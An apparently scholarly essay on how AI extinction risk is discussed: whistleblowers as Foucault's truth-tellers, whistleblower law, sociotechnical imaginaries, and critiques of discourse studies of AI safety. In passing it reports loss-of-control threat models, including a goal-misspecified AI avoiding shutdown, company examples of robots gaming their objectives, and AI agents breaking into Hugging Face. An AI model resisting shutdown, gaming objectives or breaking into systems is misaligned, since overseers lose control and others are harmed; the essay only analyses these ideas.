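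Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google in December 2020, after a dispute over the paper that the pause letter later cited. AIWI says her manager had approved the paper before executives blocked it, and that Google pushed her out. Google said she had resigned. About 7,000 people signed a letter supporting her, and members of Congress made inquiries. She lost her job after criticising a technology that her employer was counting on, so she fits Foucault's definition at least as well as the researchers who left OpenAI and Anthropic. However, Google did not object to her views on extinction, and most of her criticism of the people who fear it came later.

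Gebru and Coxon both left good jobs, but they disagree about which danger deserves attention. They can't both be right about that, so sacrifice doesn't show that a speaker is right.

### How much courage proves

Foucault wrote that if there is any proof of the parrhesiast's sincerity, "it is his courage". People seldom give up much money to issue a warning they do not believe, so listeners who learn of such a sacrifice can be fairly sure that the speaker is not lying, though she may still be mistaken.

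Suppose, for illustration, that a listener gives a warning a 50% chance of being right, a 30% chance of being an honest mistake, and a 20% chance of being a lie. He then learns that the speaker has made a sacrifice that no liar would make. He can rule out lying, which raises the chance that she is right to 50 in 80, or about 63%. Doubling the sacrifice would not raise it further, because people who are honestly mistaken make sacrifices as readily as people who are right.

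Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said in 2022 that one of the company's chatbots was sentient. Google put him on leave and then dismissed him. Hardly any researchers think he was right, though almost no one doubts that he was sincere.

Resignations also give a biased sample of opinion. The most worried researchers are the most likely to leave, and those who stay rarely publish posts saying they are fairly relaxed. A reader who counts only departures will overestimate the alarm inside a company. But some worried researchers stay because they think they can do more good from inside.

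### Telling a parrhesiast from an imitator

The Greeks also had trouble with imitators. In a democracy, any citizen can claim to speak the truth fearlessly, even one who only tells people what they want to hear. Foucault called flattery the shadow of parrhesia. The Athenians at first relied on birth and reputation to tell truth-tellers from flatterers. Later philosophers looked at how the speaker lived. The Cynics, most famously Diogenes, took this furthest by living in the street without property or privacy, so that nobody could suspect them of hiding anything.

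Hull (2018), in *The Banality of Cynicism*, argues that putting one's life on show no longer works as a method of truth-telling. Social media reward people for it, so it shocks nobody and proves very little, and a reputation for fearless truth-telling can become a brand. Listeners can't simply rely on scientific institutions instead, because these have lost authority, partly through misleading research funded by drug companies. Since Hull wrote, language models have also made it possible to produce a moving resignation letter in seconds.

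Coxon acted a little like the Cynics when he told reporters exactly when his shares would have vested. That helped, but listeners also needed to know about his OpenAI equity. His post drew more than 100 million views, which points to another difficulty. What a researcher says may end her career in one place and make her famous in another, and listeners see the fame more easily than the lost career. The danger is therefore harder to judge than it was when Plato stood in front of Dionysius, though this doesn't mean that Coxon wanted attention.

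Schwartz (2025), in *All this fearless speaking is really fearful screaming*, describes three kinds of speaker whose frankness goes wrong, the first two taken from Foucault and the third his own. Reckless speakers say whatever they think without regard for anyone else. Duplicitous speakers know they have more power than the people around them and use bold language to hide it. Unjust speakers badly misjudge the person they are confronting, for example by treating someone with little power as powerful. Schwartz's main example of a bad parrhesiast is the broadcaster Tucker Carlson, who presents himself as confronting the American elite while really addressing his viewers.

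Critics of AI companies might well call an executive's warnings duplicitous. By Schwartz's definition, they would have to show that he meant to distract people from his power, which is as hard to establish as his sincerity. Someone who blames a junior engineer for the whole industry's decisions is closer to being unjust, which is easier to see. But Schwartz's scheme is not much help in spotting an impostor among strangers online, because most of it depends on knowing people's motives.

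Listeners do better with evidence that does not depend on the speaker's character. Daniel Ellsberg, a strategic analyst at the RAND Corporation, leaked the Pentagon Papers in 1971, and readers could see from the documents how American governments had deceived them about the Vietnam War. Frances Haugen likewise took internal documents with her when she left Facebook. Both were brave, but readers did not have to treat their bravery as evidence. A document could also show that an AI company ignored its own test results, but it could not confirm a forecast of extinction.

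### Does legal protection remove the danger?

If parrhesia requires danger, a law that made speaking perfectly safe would leave the whistleblower in the position of Foucault's grammar teacher, who tells the truth but is not a parrhesiast because he risks nothing. The editorial *The ethico-politics of whistleblowing*, which treats whistleblowers as modern parrhesiasts, notes that whistleblowing has become highly regulated since the American campaigner Ralph Nader popularised the term in the early 1970s. Legislators and employers now decide in advance what people may report, to whom and in what form. A researcher who has to fit her fears into an approved form may say less than she thinks.

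Foucault's examples suggest that protection and parrhesia are compatible. In Euripides' play *The Bacchae*, a messenger with bad news fears King Pentheus's temper and asks whether he may speak freely. Pentheus promises not to punish him. Foucault called this a parrhesiastic contract. It limits the messenger's risk but does not remove it, since he has only the king's word. A whistleblower law is a similar but stronger promise, because a court can enforce it.

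Current laws still leave researchers who speak out at considerable risk. California's SB 53, signed by Governor Newsom in September 2025, was the first American state law to protect AI whistleblowers. It forbids developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against staff who handle safety risks and report a substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the act, to the authorities or certain people inside the company. It would probably not have covered Coxon, because he worked on pretraining, reported no breach and posted on X. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that the bill Newsom vetoed a year earlier defined employees more broadly.

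A 2019 European Union directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and the AI Act includes protections for people who report on AI companies. In the United States, the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would void restrictive agreements and give employees who suffer retaliation double back pay. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and it was still before Congress when AIWI described it in 2026. Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst, told Transformer that such laws work best for reports of illegal conduct. A researcher who thinks her company is lawfully building something that could kill everyone has no illegal conduct to report.

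Even winning in court may not undo the damage. Lukasz Krupski raised safety concerns at Tesla, which put him under surveillance and disciplined him. He won both of his legal cases and about £10,000, but AIWI reports that he remains unemployed. AIWI also describes a tool that OpenAI's security team built from ChatGPT to compare news stories based on leaks with internal messages and work out who had seen the information. If a parrhesiast risks at least a relationship, as Foucault said in 1984, the law cannot remove that risk, because it cannot make colleagues keep spending time with someone.

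Legal protection for employees who speak out makes their courage weaker evidence of their sincerity. Imagine 50 employees who sincerely believe that their company is hiding a danger, and 10 with a grudge who would say so without believing it. If speaking out ends a career, perhaps 5 of the 50 come forward and none of the 10, so listeners can trust that every speaker is sincere. If the law protects them well, perhaps 40 of the 50 and 8 of the 10 come forward, and one speaker in six is insincere. A newspaper reader who can judge only the speaker's character is then slightly worse off, but an investigator who can open the company's files is much better off, because she has 40 sincere reports to follow up instead of 5.

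Lawrence Lessig, the Harvard law professor who represented the Right to Warn group without charge, compared such protections to fire alarms in schools. A school lets anyone set off the alarm, brave or not, and then sends someone to check for a fire.

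## Sociotechnical imaginaries of AI futures

Researchers who resign over AI usually describe their own fears about the future. Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and technology policy at Harvard's Kennedy School, asks how many people come to share a vision of the future, so that ministries fund it and engineers work towards it. She calls such a vision a sociotechnical imaginary. CASTAC (2024), a blog on the anthropology of technology, describes one example, the widespread faith among the Dutch that their engineers can solve any problem with water.

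### Four conditions

Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim coined the term "sociotechnical imaginaries" in a 2009 paper on nuclear power in the United States and South Korea, applying it to the visions that nations pursue through technical projects. In 2015 Jasanoff extended it to companies, social movements and professional societies, and defined imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures". She added that these visions draw on shared ideas of a social order that science and technology can bring about and that will support science and technology in turn.

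A sociotechnical imaginary must be collectively held. According to *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries*, from Jasanoff's Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society, an individual's vision does not qualify until others adopt it and people start working to make it real. The sociologist Stephen Hilgartner calls the earlier stage a vanguard vision. Eliezer Yudkowsky's friendly superintelligence was a vanguard vision when only a few people on mailing lists believed in it.

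Institutions must also have given the vision some stability, for example through laws, budgets or professional routines. *Shaping the future* (Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne, 2025), a review of 306 articles that use the concept, describes a Swedish case that met this condition better than the previous condition. Technical experts and some policymakers backed technologies for removing carbon dioxide from the air, but the idea never caught on in wider society.

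Performing a vision publicly means acting it out in front of others, as President Eisenhower did in December 1953 when he told the United Nations about the peaceful uses of the atom. The Bletchley Park summit did something similar for the safe development of AI. The last condition, that people want the future in question, is the hardest to apply to talk of extinction.

Hendriks and colleagues distinguish imaginaries from expectations, which are claims about a technology's near future that people use to attract money and allies. German industry associations created expectations when they told firms how networked factories would cut their costs. The imaginary was a broader picture of Germany's industrial future. A company that tells investors what its next model will do is also creating an expectation, which is weak evidence of what its staff or customers want society to become.

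### Imaginaries and discourses

Jasanoff's imaginaries have much in common with Foucault's discourses. Neither belongs to any one person or group, and both make some policies look natural while others hardly come up. Jasanoff starts from the idea that knowledge and social order shape each other, which she calls co-production and which is close to Foucault's power-knowledge.

Discursive formations and sociotechnical imaginaries group people differently, however. Yudkowsky and Marc Andreessen can belong to the same discursive formation even though they are opponents, but they do not share an imaginary, because Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop and Andreessen wants it to speed up.

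Jasanoff is also interested in what people hope for, which Foucault's archaeology leaves out. She draws on the philosopher Charles Taylor, who wrote about how societies understand themselves. Her programme's *Methodological Pointers* therefore recommends studying films, advertisements, interviews and observation as well as documents, and warns that official texts tend to favour the imaginations of elites. *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project* says that imaginaries are "not mainly defined by discourse" and often go with the exercise of state power. This distinguishes them from patterns in media coverage, as the programme intended, but less clearly from Foucault's discourses, which depended on institutions such as hospitals and courts.

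Bacchi (2022) objects to the concept of sociotechnical imaginaries on Foucauldian grounds. She asks which "collective" is supposed to be doing the imagining, since phrases such as "the American sociotechnical imagination" hide disagreement among Americans. Jasanoff traces many imaginaries to a nation's political culture, and Bacchi has written a genealogy of that term. The term emerged in the 1920s, when strikes and riots had made people worry about America's stability, and it gave an impression of unity. Bacchi also complains that researchers turn imaginaries into things that make other things happen, much as Dreyfus and Rabinow had complained about Foucault's rules.

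Svea Kiesewetter, Lina Rahm and Johanna Tangnäs, who combine Bacchi's method with Jasanoff's, replied on Bacchi's website that Jasanoff allows several imaginaries to coexist in one society. They suggest reading "collectively imagined" as "often represented as". A researcher can support this weaker claim from documents without knowing what anybody believes, but the claim omits most of what distinguishes an imaginary from a discourse. To keep the stronger claim, a researcher has to find out whether people share the vision.

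### Can extinction be an imaginary?

Hardly anybody wants humanity to die out, so extinction seems to fail Jasanoff's fourth condition. But CASTAC quotes a later page of her 2015 chapter, where the definition also covers visions "of resistance against the undesirable". *Methodological Pointers* mentions "postwar imaginaries of nuclear and biological catastrophe", which films such as *Godzilla* helped to define. However, Futures Garden's *Sociotechnical Imaginaries from Jasanoff*, part of a master's thesis, reports that she deliberately puts desirable futures first. She thinks efforts to build new technological futures begin with hopes of social progress, even though fears come with them.

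Her definition also refers to forms of social life and social order, and neither would exist after extinction. It therefore makes more sense to treat extinction as the danger that gives an imaginary its urgency than as an imaginary itself. The Dutch imaginary is of a country safe behind its dikes, and people value it because of the threat of floods. Eisenhower's vision of peaceful atomic energy likewise appealed to people who had heard about Hiroshima.

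People who fear extinction from AI have at least two safe futures in mind. In one, engineers solve alignment and a superintelligence cures diseases and makes everyone richer. This future fits the definition of a sociotechnical imaginary easily, since people would reach it through advances in technology. In the other, governments stop anyone from building superintelligence. This future depends on holding technology back, so it fits only the definition's clause about resistance. It also resembles what the Harvard programme's *Imaginations of Resistance* describes, where people use imagination to oppose states' dominant visions. Sam Altman signed the 2023 statement on extinction and runs a company that is trying to build the first future, while Yudkowsky wants the second, at least for now. A researcher who speaks of "the existential-risk imaginary" therefore groups together people who share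 a fear but want incompatible futures.

Jasanoff has doubts about the fear that AI could cause human extinction. In a Harvard Gazette podcast (2024), she said she was struck by "how inexplicit this idea of threat is", with very little said about how extinction would happen. Her complaint is fair to much of the media and fiction she was discussing, but less fair to specialists. They do set out steps from a badly specified goal to a loss of control, although nobody has observed that last step.

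Polls give some idea of how many people share the fear. According to the magazine New Humanist, the share of Britons who put AI among the three most likely causes of human extinction rose from 7% in 2022 to 17% in 2023, and 39% of Americans told YouGov in 2024 that they were concerned AI might end the human race. RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of AI researchers surveyed said existential risk worried them most. In the survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, many researchers gave an outcome as bad as extinction at least a 10% chance. The two results are compatible, because someone can think a disaster possible and worry more about something else. Respondents were not asked which safe future they wanted, so these polls measure a shared fear and not a shared imaginary.

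### Four governments' strategies

Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach's 2022 study, similar in design to Jasanoff's first comparisons of nations, examined AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. According to the summary in Oldenburg and Papyshev's *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), all four governments presented AI as inevitable, disruptive and revolutionary, placed it in a long history of technical progress, and said that society could not do without it. They argued that the state had to take the lead because AI's future was uncertain. Their visions otherwise differed along cultural, political and economic lines.

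These strategies meet most of Jasanoff's conditions. Governments published them to promote a future they wanted, and a national strategy can commit ministries to act. The documents cannot show whether citizens share the vision, so the "collective" is a government and its advisers. Strategies from four large powers also tell us little about the futures imagined in Kenya or Brazil.

The strategies may be similar partly because they are the same kind of document. Officials writing a national AI plan have to say that AI matters and that the government should act, or they would have no reason to publish one. Comparing these plans with national strategies for other technologies, such as hydrogen or quantum computing, would show how much of the language is specific to AI. The paper first appeared online in 2021, so it also cannot cover governments' later interest in the risk of losing control of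 AI.

Bareis and Katzenbach argued that such visions create a lock-in, because a government that has invested needs returns and people expect it to keep its promises. This is plausible, but lock-in would develop over years, so it can't be observed by reading the plans. Testing the claim would mean following budgets to see whether the governments that promised most kept spending after disappointing results.

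### 302 replies to a draft law

Onur Bakiner (2023) analysed a much larger and more varied sample, 302 papers responding to the European Union's draft AI Act, and called the imaginaries he found pluralistic. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev, the respondents disagreed about what AI fundamentally is, how it relates to society, politics and law, how far law can or should steer technology, and how much the law should intervene in scientific debates. Different kinds of organisation described the problems differently, and they also disagreed with the lawmakers about what form legal oversight should take.

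This design gives better evidence that a view is shared, because a researcher can count the separate organisations that express it. It also addresses part of Bacchi's complaint, since Bakiner looked for disagreement, which Pham and Davies could not see in the Commission's own documents.

However, the respondents were not a representative sample of Europeans, because they had to know about the draft, have a stake in it, and find someone to write the reply. Powell and McKelvey, in *AI policymaking as drama* (2024), draw on their experience of contributing to AI policy in Britain and Canada, and compare such consultations to theatre. They found that talk of inevitability and hype came to dominate, and that experts often had ambivalent roles. A company's reply may therefore reflect a negotiating position rather than what its staff hope for. The Commission was also asking about things like hiring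 software, so few respondents had a reason to mention extinction, and their silence would be weak evidence of whether they feared it.

Some of what Bakiner counts as imaginaries may not qualify. Two companies can hope for the same prosperous Europe full of AI and still disagree about how strictly the law should supervise AI. *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project* distinguishes imaginaries from policy agendas, which are more explicit and more closely tied to one issue. A reply to a consultation about a bill is much closer to an agenda. To identify the imaginary behind it, a researcher has to infer what sort of society the writer takes for granted, and two careful readers could well disagree about that.

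### Three manifestos

Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev compared three texts by asking the same questions of each, under four headings. Each text represents one camp in the argument about AI risk. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which grew out of the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, published *The Problem* in 2025. Andreessen published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in 2023. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Timnit Gebru founded after losing her job at Google, published its *Research Philosophy* in 2022.

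| Dimension | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision of the future | Superintelligence wipes out humanity unless governments halt or strictly limit it | Growth and technology bring abundance | Technology serves marginalised communities |
| Social order and values | Survival comes first, and everyone loses if AI has the wrong goals | Entrepreneurs lead and regulators get in the way | Communities share in research and get paid for it |
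| Science and technology | Discovery may pass out of human hands | Technology can solve every material problem | Research is political, and some things are better not built |
| What people can do | Agree on a global "off switch" | Free the markets | Organise, redistribute power and refuse |

They concluded that all three camps treat the future as largely fixed unless people adopt that camp's remedy, and that this narrows the range of policies governments will consider. They prefer a pragmatic approach in which governments run pilot programmes, record what goes wrong, and revise the rules.

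The sample can support a useful comparison of three texts, but it can't establish that anyone besides the writers holds the visions in them. Oldenburg and Papyshev call their analysis a snapshot and chose writers who are prominent in their communities, but those communities may not share the writers' views. On the Harvard programme's account, one man's vision, such as Andreessen's, is not an imaginary until others take it up. Many people may have done so, but showing it would require speeches, donations or company policies that reflect his ideas. MIRI is at one end of its own camp, since many people who fear extinction work at companies building advanced AI.

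The three documents also have different purposes. MIRI tries to prove that a disaster is coming, while Andreessen tries to rally supporters. DAIR mostly explains how it intends to do research, including that participants should be paid. It is therefore not very surprising that MIRI says more about the end of the world.

### Is determinism the right word?

Technological determinists think technology will take a certain course whatever people do. The governments in Bareis and Katzenbach's study came fairly close to this view, because they presented AI's arrival as inevitable and treated who would lead as the main open question.

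MIRI says that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity if companies go on as they are, and it asks governments to stop them by treaty. This position is neither determinist nor fatalist, because it assumes that governments can still prevent the disaster. Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that MIRI sees a narrow window for action, but they still call its account "explicitly fatalistic".

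DAIR fits the determinist label even less well, because it claims a right to refuse harmful technology even when it could be built. Oldenburg and Papyshev find determinism in its belief that AI will reproduce existing inequalities unless people resist, but this is again a conditional warning. They also say that some critical scholars make governance look futile, while noting that the same camp favours regulation and influenced the AI Act. Andreessen comes closest of the three to determinism, since he is sure that free markets and technology lead to prosperity. Yet he fears that regulators could bring stagnation instead, which is presumably why he wrote a manifesto.

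A weaker version of the conclusion still holds. Each writer presents one kind of remedy as the only adequate one, and a minister who read only MIRI would probably spend little time on pilot programmes. Whether that is a fault depends on whether MIRI is right, since an engineer who correctly warns that a bridge is about to collapse also narrows the options, to the benefit of drivers.

Oldenburg and Papyshev compare AI with nuclear power, where the American regulator revised its rules after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima. They acknowledge that, according to MIRI, there would be no second chance after an AI catastrophe. They reply that most AI failures so far have been observable and correctable, but leave open whether the comparison holds. Their case for learning by trial and error depends on whether it does, because people must survive their errors to learn from them.

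Oldenburg and Papyshev also list policies that they think such visions have shaped, including President Biden's 2023 order, which required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They think this threshold reflects an assumption that more computing power steadily brings more danger, but officials may simply have picked something they could measure. Oldenburg and Papyshev say that they do not know how ideas reach policymakers, and suggest interviewing the people involved. Earlier drafts of the policies would also help. Matching wording showed that British officials had adopted a think tank's definition of frontier AI in 2023, but a general sense that AI is inevitable could have come from anywhere.

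## Discourse studies of AI safety and extinction talk

Oldenburg and Papyshev compared three manifestos, a small basis for conclusions about a whole debate. Other researchers have worked with larger collections, including peer-reviewed papers, company web pages and more than a million tweets. Several of them use critical discourse analysis, a family of methods for studying how wording makes particular arrangements of power look natural. Siegfried Jäger and Florentine Maier work in a branch based directly on Foucault's work. They ask what counts as knowledge in a set of texts, how it came to count and what power goes with it. Researchers have now applied their method to the safety pages of AI companies.

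### Choosing the texts

Bareis and colleagues wanted to know what writers take for granted when they describe AI escaping human control. On 27 September 2024 they searched Scopus and Web of Science, two large indexes of academic research, for papers that mentioned AI alongside phrases such as "existential risk" or "human extinction". They got 233 results, 45 of them duplicates. They read the abstracts of the other 188 and kept 110 papers, then read those in full and kept 81.

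They expected the indexes' standards to guarantee careful argument, but they left out books, forums and laboratories' own reports, where much of the case for worrying about extinction appeared. Some of the papers they found are marginal, such as one that applies the Catholic theologian Romano Guardini's ideas to "evil machines". Others attack the extinction argument, so the 81 papers were not all written by people who believe it. The search also took place nearly two years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face.

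*What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) examines what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic tell the public, choosing these companies because their chatbots are widely used. De and colleagues searched each company's website for seven words such as "harm", "trust" and "safety", and took the top 25 results per company. By July 2025 they had 75 documents: 38 news updates, 28 opinion pieces and 9 help or research pages. They say they excluded duplicates and irrelevant pages, so they presumably replaced these to keep 25 per company. The top results are roughly what a curious customer would find, which suits a study of public communication, but De and colleagues acknowledge that they reveal little about what happens inside the companies.

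For *Creating certainty where there is none* (2025), Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat chose 31 English texts by hand, mostly from the year after ChatGPT's release. The writers include investors, computer scientists, economists and journalists. The researchers classed 13 texts as by enthusiasts, 10 as by "catastrophists", 5 as by critics of both and 3 as presenting several views. Choosing by hand makes sense for a study of famous texts, but the size of each group reflects the researchers' choices, not how common each opinion was.

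At the other extreme, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, collected 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.39 million tweets from verified accounts. They searched for general terms, including "chatbot", "big data" and "autonomous vehicle", so most of this material is not about extinction. The tweets stop on 20 April 2023, shortly before Twitter closed researchers' access, so they cover the pause letter but end about six weeks before the statement on extinction. The newspapers run to June 2024. The researchers also held 57 interviews with people who work in AI, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023.

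### Reading and checking

Most of these researchers coded their material, which means they labelled passages so that they could compare all those with the same label. Two people may label the same passage differently, so a second reader is a useful check. Bareis and colleagues had at least two people read each paper using a shared list of questions. Ankolika De drafted the labels for the company documents, and she and Gabriel Lima separately coded small random batches and revised the labels until they were satisfied. De then coded the whole collection alone. Neither team gives a figure for how often its readers agreed, but both have put their lists of texts online, so others could repeat the work.

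Bareis and colleagues also give almost no counts for their findings. They write that "many" papers compare machines with humans, that a "considerable proportion" define AI by consciousness or something like it, and that "almost no" paper discusses the material conditions of AI development. A reader cannot tell whether "a considerable proportion" means 15 papers or 50, though with only 81 papers they could easily have given the number.

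Anthis and colleagues could not read millions of texts, so they used a computer model to find the topics. The model represents each word as a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where words used in similar contexts are close together. An algorithm then finds a limited set of building blocks that can be combined to approximate all the words. Each building block is a topic, which the researchers interpret using the words nearest to it and the texts that fit it best.

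This method can show that articles about losing control of AI became more common, but it can't reliably show whether a journalist mentioned the idea to endorse it or to make fun of it. This is one reason the researchers also interviewed people about the topics the model had found, and let them bring up others. None of the other studies asked speakers what they meant.

The first author coded all the interviews alone. Anthis and colleagues defend this by arguing that requiring coders to agree imposes the standards of one kind of research on another. Two careful readers can interpret an interview differently, but a second coder would still have shown how much the results depend on who did the coding.

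The interviews are also the only part of any of these studies that follows people over time. Thirteen people took part in both years, before and after ChatGPT made AI a public subject. This is close to the repeated survey needed to find out whether better machines changed experts' minds, but thirteen people recruited through LinkedIn events are too few to settle that question, and the interviewers were not trying to.

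### How the texts describe AI

Many of the 81 papers define AI by comparing it with people. Bareis and colleagues trace this habit to Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation, and also find it in tests for current models. One such test, "Humanity's Last Exam", was originally going to be called "Humanity's Last Stand".

Some papers go further and predict that machines will become conscious. According to one, an AI will develop motivations once it becomes aware of its "own mortality". Bareis and colleagues object that these writers assume consciousness will simply appear as computing improves, without explaining how. The objection is sound, but it doesn't affect the argument that Swoboda and colleagues set out, because a system with a badly specified goal would have reason to avoid being switched off whether or not it felt anything. Another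 of the 81 papers, by Leonard Dung, describes dangerous AI only by its abilities, such as planning, persuading and hacking.

Bareis and colleagues also did not review a comparison group of AI papers that ignore extinction, so they cannot say whether writers who fear it compare machines with people more than others do. Anthis and colleagues found that people across the press, social media and the industry argue about whether AI is a tool or something more like a mind, which suggests that the habit is general. People were already attributing understanding to ELIZA, a simple chatbot, in the 1960s.

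Bareis and colleagues also object to the use of numbers. One paper, for example, gives a 5% probability that human-level AI will appear within a few years. Borrowing a phrase from the historian Theodore Porter, they call such figures "technologies of distance", because a number makes its author look like an impartial expert. That may be true, but they did not ask any readers. A number also exposes its author to being wrong more than a word like "plausible" does.

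Their most useful finding is that the papers contain so little about chips, money, electricity and politics. A machine that improves itself needs hardware, and David Thorstad, one of the few exceptions, argues that physical limits and diminishing returns would slow it down. However, the omission may be peculiar to the journals, because the search would not have found a forum post on chip supply. Elsewhere, people worried about AI follow hardware closely, and President Biden's 2023 executive order included a computing-power threshold.

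### How the texts describe the people responsible

AI companies are responsible for their models, but De and colleagues found that the companies spread responsibility widely in their documents. Anthropic writes "We know we can't do this work alone" and invites others to help. Google expects users not to trust AI more than it deserves. OpenAI declares that "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", but nobody could enforce that duty in court.

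De and colleagues conclude that the companies are vague about accountability, meaning who must answer for actual harm. They are right that the companies write far more about future care than about past damage. But they also quote Google recommending that governments leave liability law alone until research shows that existing contract and tort law has failed, which is quite a definite position and one that suits Google.

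Some of the readings in *What is Safety?* are hard to test. De and colleagues read Google's claim that self-regulation works best in most cases as a claim to authority. Google also says that some uses of AI would change society so much that "to delegate such decisions to companies would be undemocratic". De and colleagues read this the same way, because it treats such cases as exceptions. If both statements count, it is hard to imagine one from Google that would not. A better test would be whether a company supports a specific rule that would burden it, as Anthropic did, rather half-heartedly, when it commented on California's SB 1047.

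The analysis of metaphors is more convincing. Anthropic compares safety testing with radiation monitoring at nuclear power stations and flight tests for new aircraft. Google explains badly specified goals with a cleaning robot that hides dirt under the carpet and a robot barista that throws the cup because that is the fastest way to deliver coffee. De and colleagues argue that such comparisons make the danger look enormous but manageable by experts. The companies may not want everything these comparisons imply. Government inspectors can shut a nuclear power station, and a new airliner cannot carry passengers until a regulator approves it. Campaigners can therefore use the companies' own metaphors against them, a kind of reversal that Foucault counted as a historical event.

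Garibay-Petersen and colleagues make a related complaint, that public talk presents AI as able to act while hiding the people who build it. One of their examples is the 2023 pause letter, but its signatories named the laboratories as being in an "out-of-control race to develop and deploy ever more powerful digital minds" and wanted governments to stop them. The complaint applies better to Sam Altman, who told Congress that government and industry could manage the risks together but said little about who was creating them.

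They also object to the word "humanity" because it suggests that AI affects everyone equally, when it harms certain workers and minorities most. They are right about hiring software. Extinction is the one case where the word would be accurate, although some people would still have had more say beforehand than others.

### Whether the researchers judge the danger

Anthis and colleagues say their aim is mainly descriptive, and they take no position on whether AI will cause a catastrophe. However, they write that humanity is entering "the era of transformative AI", a phrase many sceptics would dispute.

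De and colleagues also set out to describe how companies construct the idea of safety. This does not require judging whether the models are safe, but their wording sometimes implies a judgement. They write that company metaphors create a landscape of "hypothetical threats" and leave practical mitigation "largely unaddressed", but a few pages earlier they list the companies' mitigation measures, including monitoring for misuse and paying people to attack the models before release. They also say the companies' invitations to participate are often symbolic. To show that, they would have to find out what the companies did with the advice they received.

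Bareis and colleagues judge how seriously to take futures in which AI escapes control. They say that these futures can "neither be proven or disproven", only judged more or less plausible, and conclude that they are closer to "wishful worries", a term for "problems that it would be nice to have", than to developments that governments must prioritise. But they reached this verdict by reading papers, and even if most papers argued badly, that would tell us very little about whether AI will escape control. To judge that, they would have needed to examine the best arguments they could find, including those outside the journals, or the behaviour of AI systems.

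Garibay-Petersen and colleagues come closer to doing this, because they compare what commentators say with research on what AI systems can do. Readers can check this kind of evidence, but it quickly goes out of date. For example, they cite a 2024 paper by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen as finding that claims that GPT-4 passed the Turing test were unfounded. In 2025, Jones and Bergen reported that people took a newer model, GPT-4.5, for the human in 73% of conversations when it was instructed to adopt a persona. Neither result shows that a machine thinks, but critics who base their arguments on what machines cannot do have to keep checking whether those limits still hold.

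Foucault's critic Jürgen Habermas offers a different way to judge the warnings. He held that anyone who speaks to reach an understanding claims that what she says is true, that she means it, and that it is right by norms her listeners can accept. Listeners can reject a statement that fails on any of these counts.

Critics can use this test to reject the extinction argument on the grounds that it depends on a confused idea of the mind as mere computation, that the company heads who repeat it have money at stake, and that it relies on valuing distant generations in a way most of the world never agreed to. This approach does openly address whether the argument is true. But a machine might out-plan people without having a mind in the full sense, just as a chess program wins without understanding what a game is. Sincerity is a property of speakers, not arguments, so even if Altman were insincere,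 Geoffrey Hinton could make the same argument and mean it. And people can object to everyone alive now being killed without caring about people born in a million years.

### Whether critics get the same treatment

The studies differ most in how they handle writers who share the researchers' own doubts.

| Study | Material | Who read it | Judges the danger? | Treatment of critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
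| Bareis and colleagues | 81 academic papers | At least two people per paper | Yes, as implausible | Praised as exceptions |
| De and colleagues | 75 company documents | Two people for samples, one for the rest | Not openly | Not in the collection |
| Garibay-Petersen and colleagues | 31 public texts | Close reading, no coding scheme | Partly, by checking technical claims | Five texts, some scrutiny |
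| Anthis and colleagues | News, tweets, 57 interviews | Computer model, one person for interviews | No | Mixed in with everyone else |

Bareis and colleagues end with a list of questions for spotting dubious claims about AI risk, which cover the tone, the imagery, the author's interests and whether the argument takes account of economic conditions. The questions are good, but Bareis and colleagues do not apply them to the critics in their own collection. They admire a commentary in which Leggett compares runaway AI with the capitalist economy and writes that we have built a corporate machine for manipulating people that is "infinitely better, already, at this task than any human is". The same claim about a chatbot would be an ideal example of the exaggeration their questions are meant to catch.

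Garibay-Petersen and colleagues are more even-handed. They notice that Timnit Gebru and her co-authors, in their reply to the pause letter, also wrote that "it is indeed time to act", and that all three camps assume fast change calls for immediate action. But they are less careful with a 2021 paper on large language models that Gebru co-wrote, using it both as an example of what critics say and as evidence that critics are right about inequality.

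Braun and Zanotti (2026), in *Challenging the Cosmocracy of Certainty*, extend the criticism to people who call for ethical rules. They argue that these appeals usually start by treating AI as one finished thing, without naming particular actors or types of technology, and that even critical writers reinforce this view. Critics can make the same mistake about the people they criticise. Bareis and colleagues write of "the AI X-risk discourse" as if it were a single thing that decides what to leave out, although several of the 81 papers they study contradict one another.

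### The disagreement over Andreessen

Treating many people as one discourse can lead to plain errors. Bareis and colleagues write that the ties of the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen to Vice President JD Vance helped move "the AI X-risk agenda" to the centre of American policymaking. They cite no source for this, and elsewhere they describe Andreessen as coming from the longtermist movement.

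Garibay-Petersen and colleagues quote Andreessen saying nearly the opposite. He wanted the big companies to build AI "as fast and aggressively as they can" and warned against protecting them from competition because of "incorrect claims of AI risk". Oldenburg and Papyshev also treat him as an opponent of the people who fear extinction. Anthis and colleagues cite a classification of AI news that lists existential risk and effective accelerationism as separate narratives. Andreessen has supported effective accelerationism, the movement for faster development. Vance told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

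The evidence is clearly against Bareis and colleagues here. They may have meant that Andreessen, like those who fear extinction, expects AI to transform everything, but a label that covers both people who want to stop superintelligence and people who want it sooner is useless for tracing who influenced policy. Brennan objected to the same kind of grouping in Gebru and Torres's work.

The error also weakens their account of American politics. Apart from Andreessen's circle, their main examples are SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, and the alliance between Elon Musk and President Trump. Musk has warned about AI for years, but Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, when Musk was one of his closest allies.

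### What the talk does to its audience

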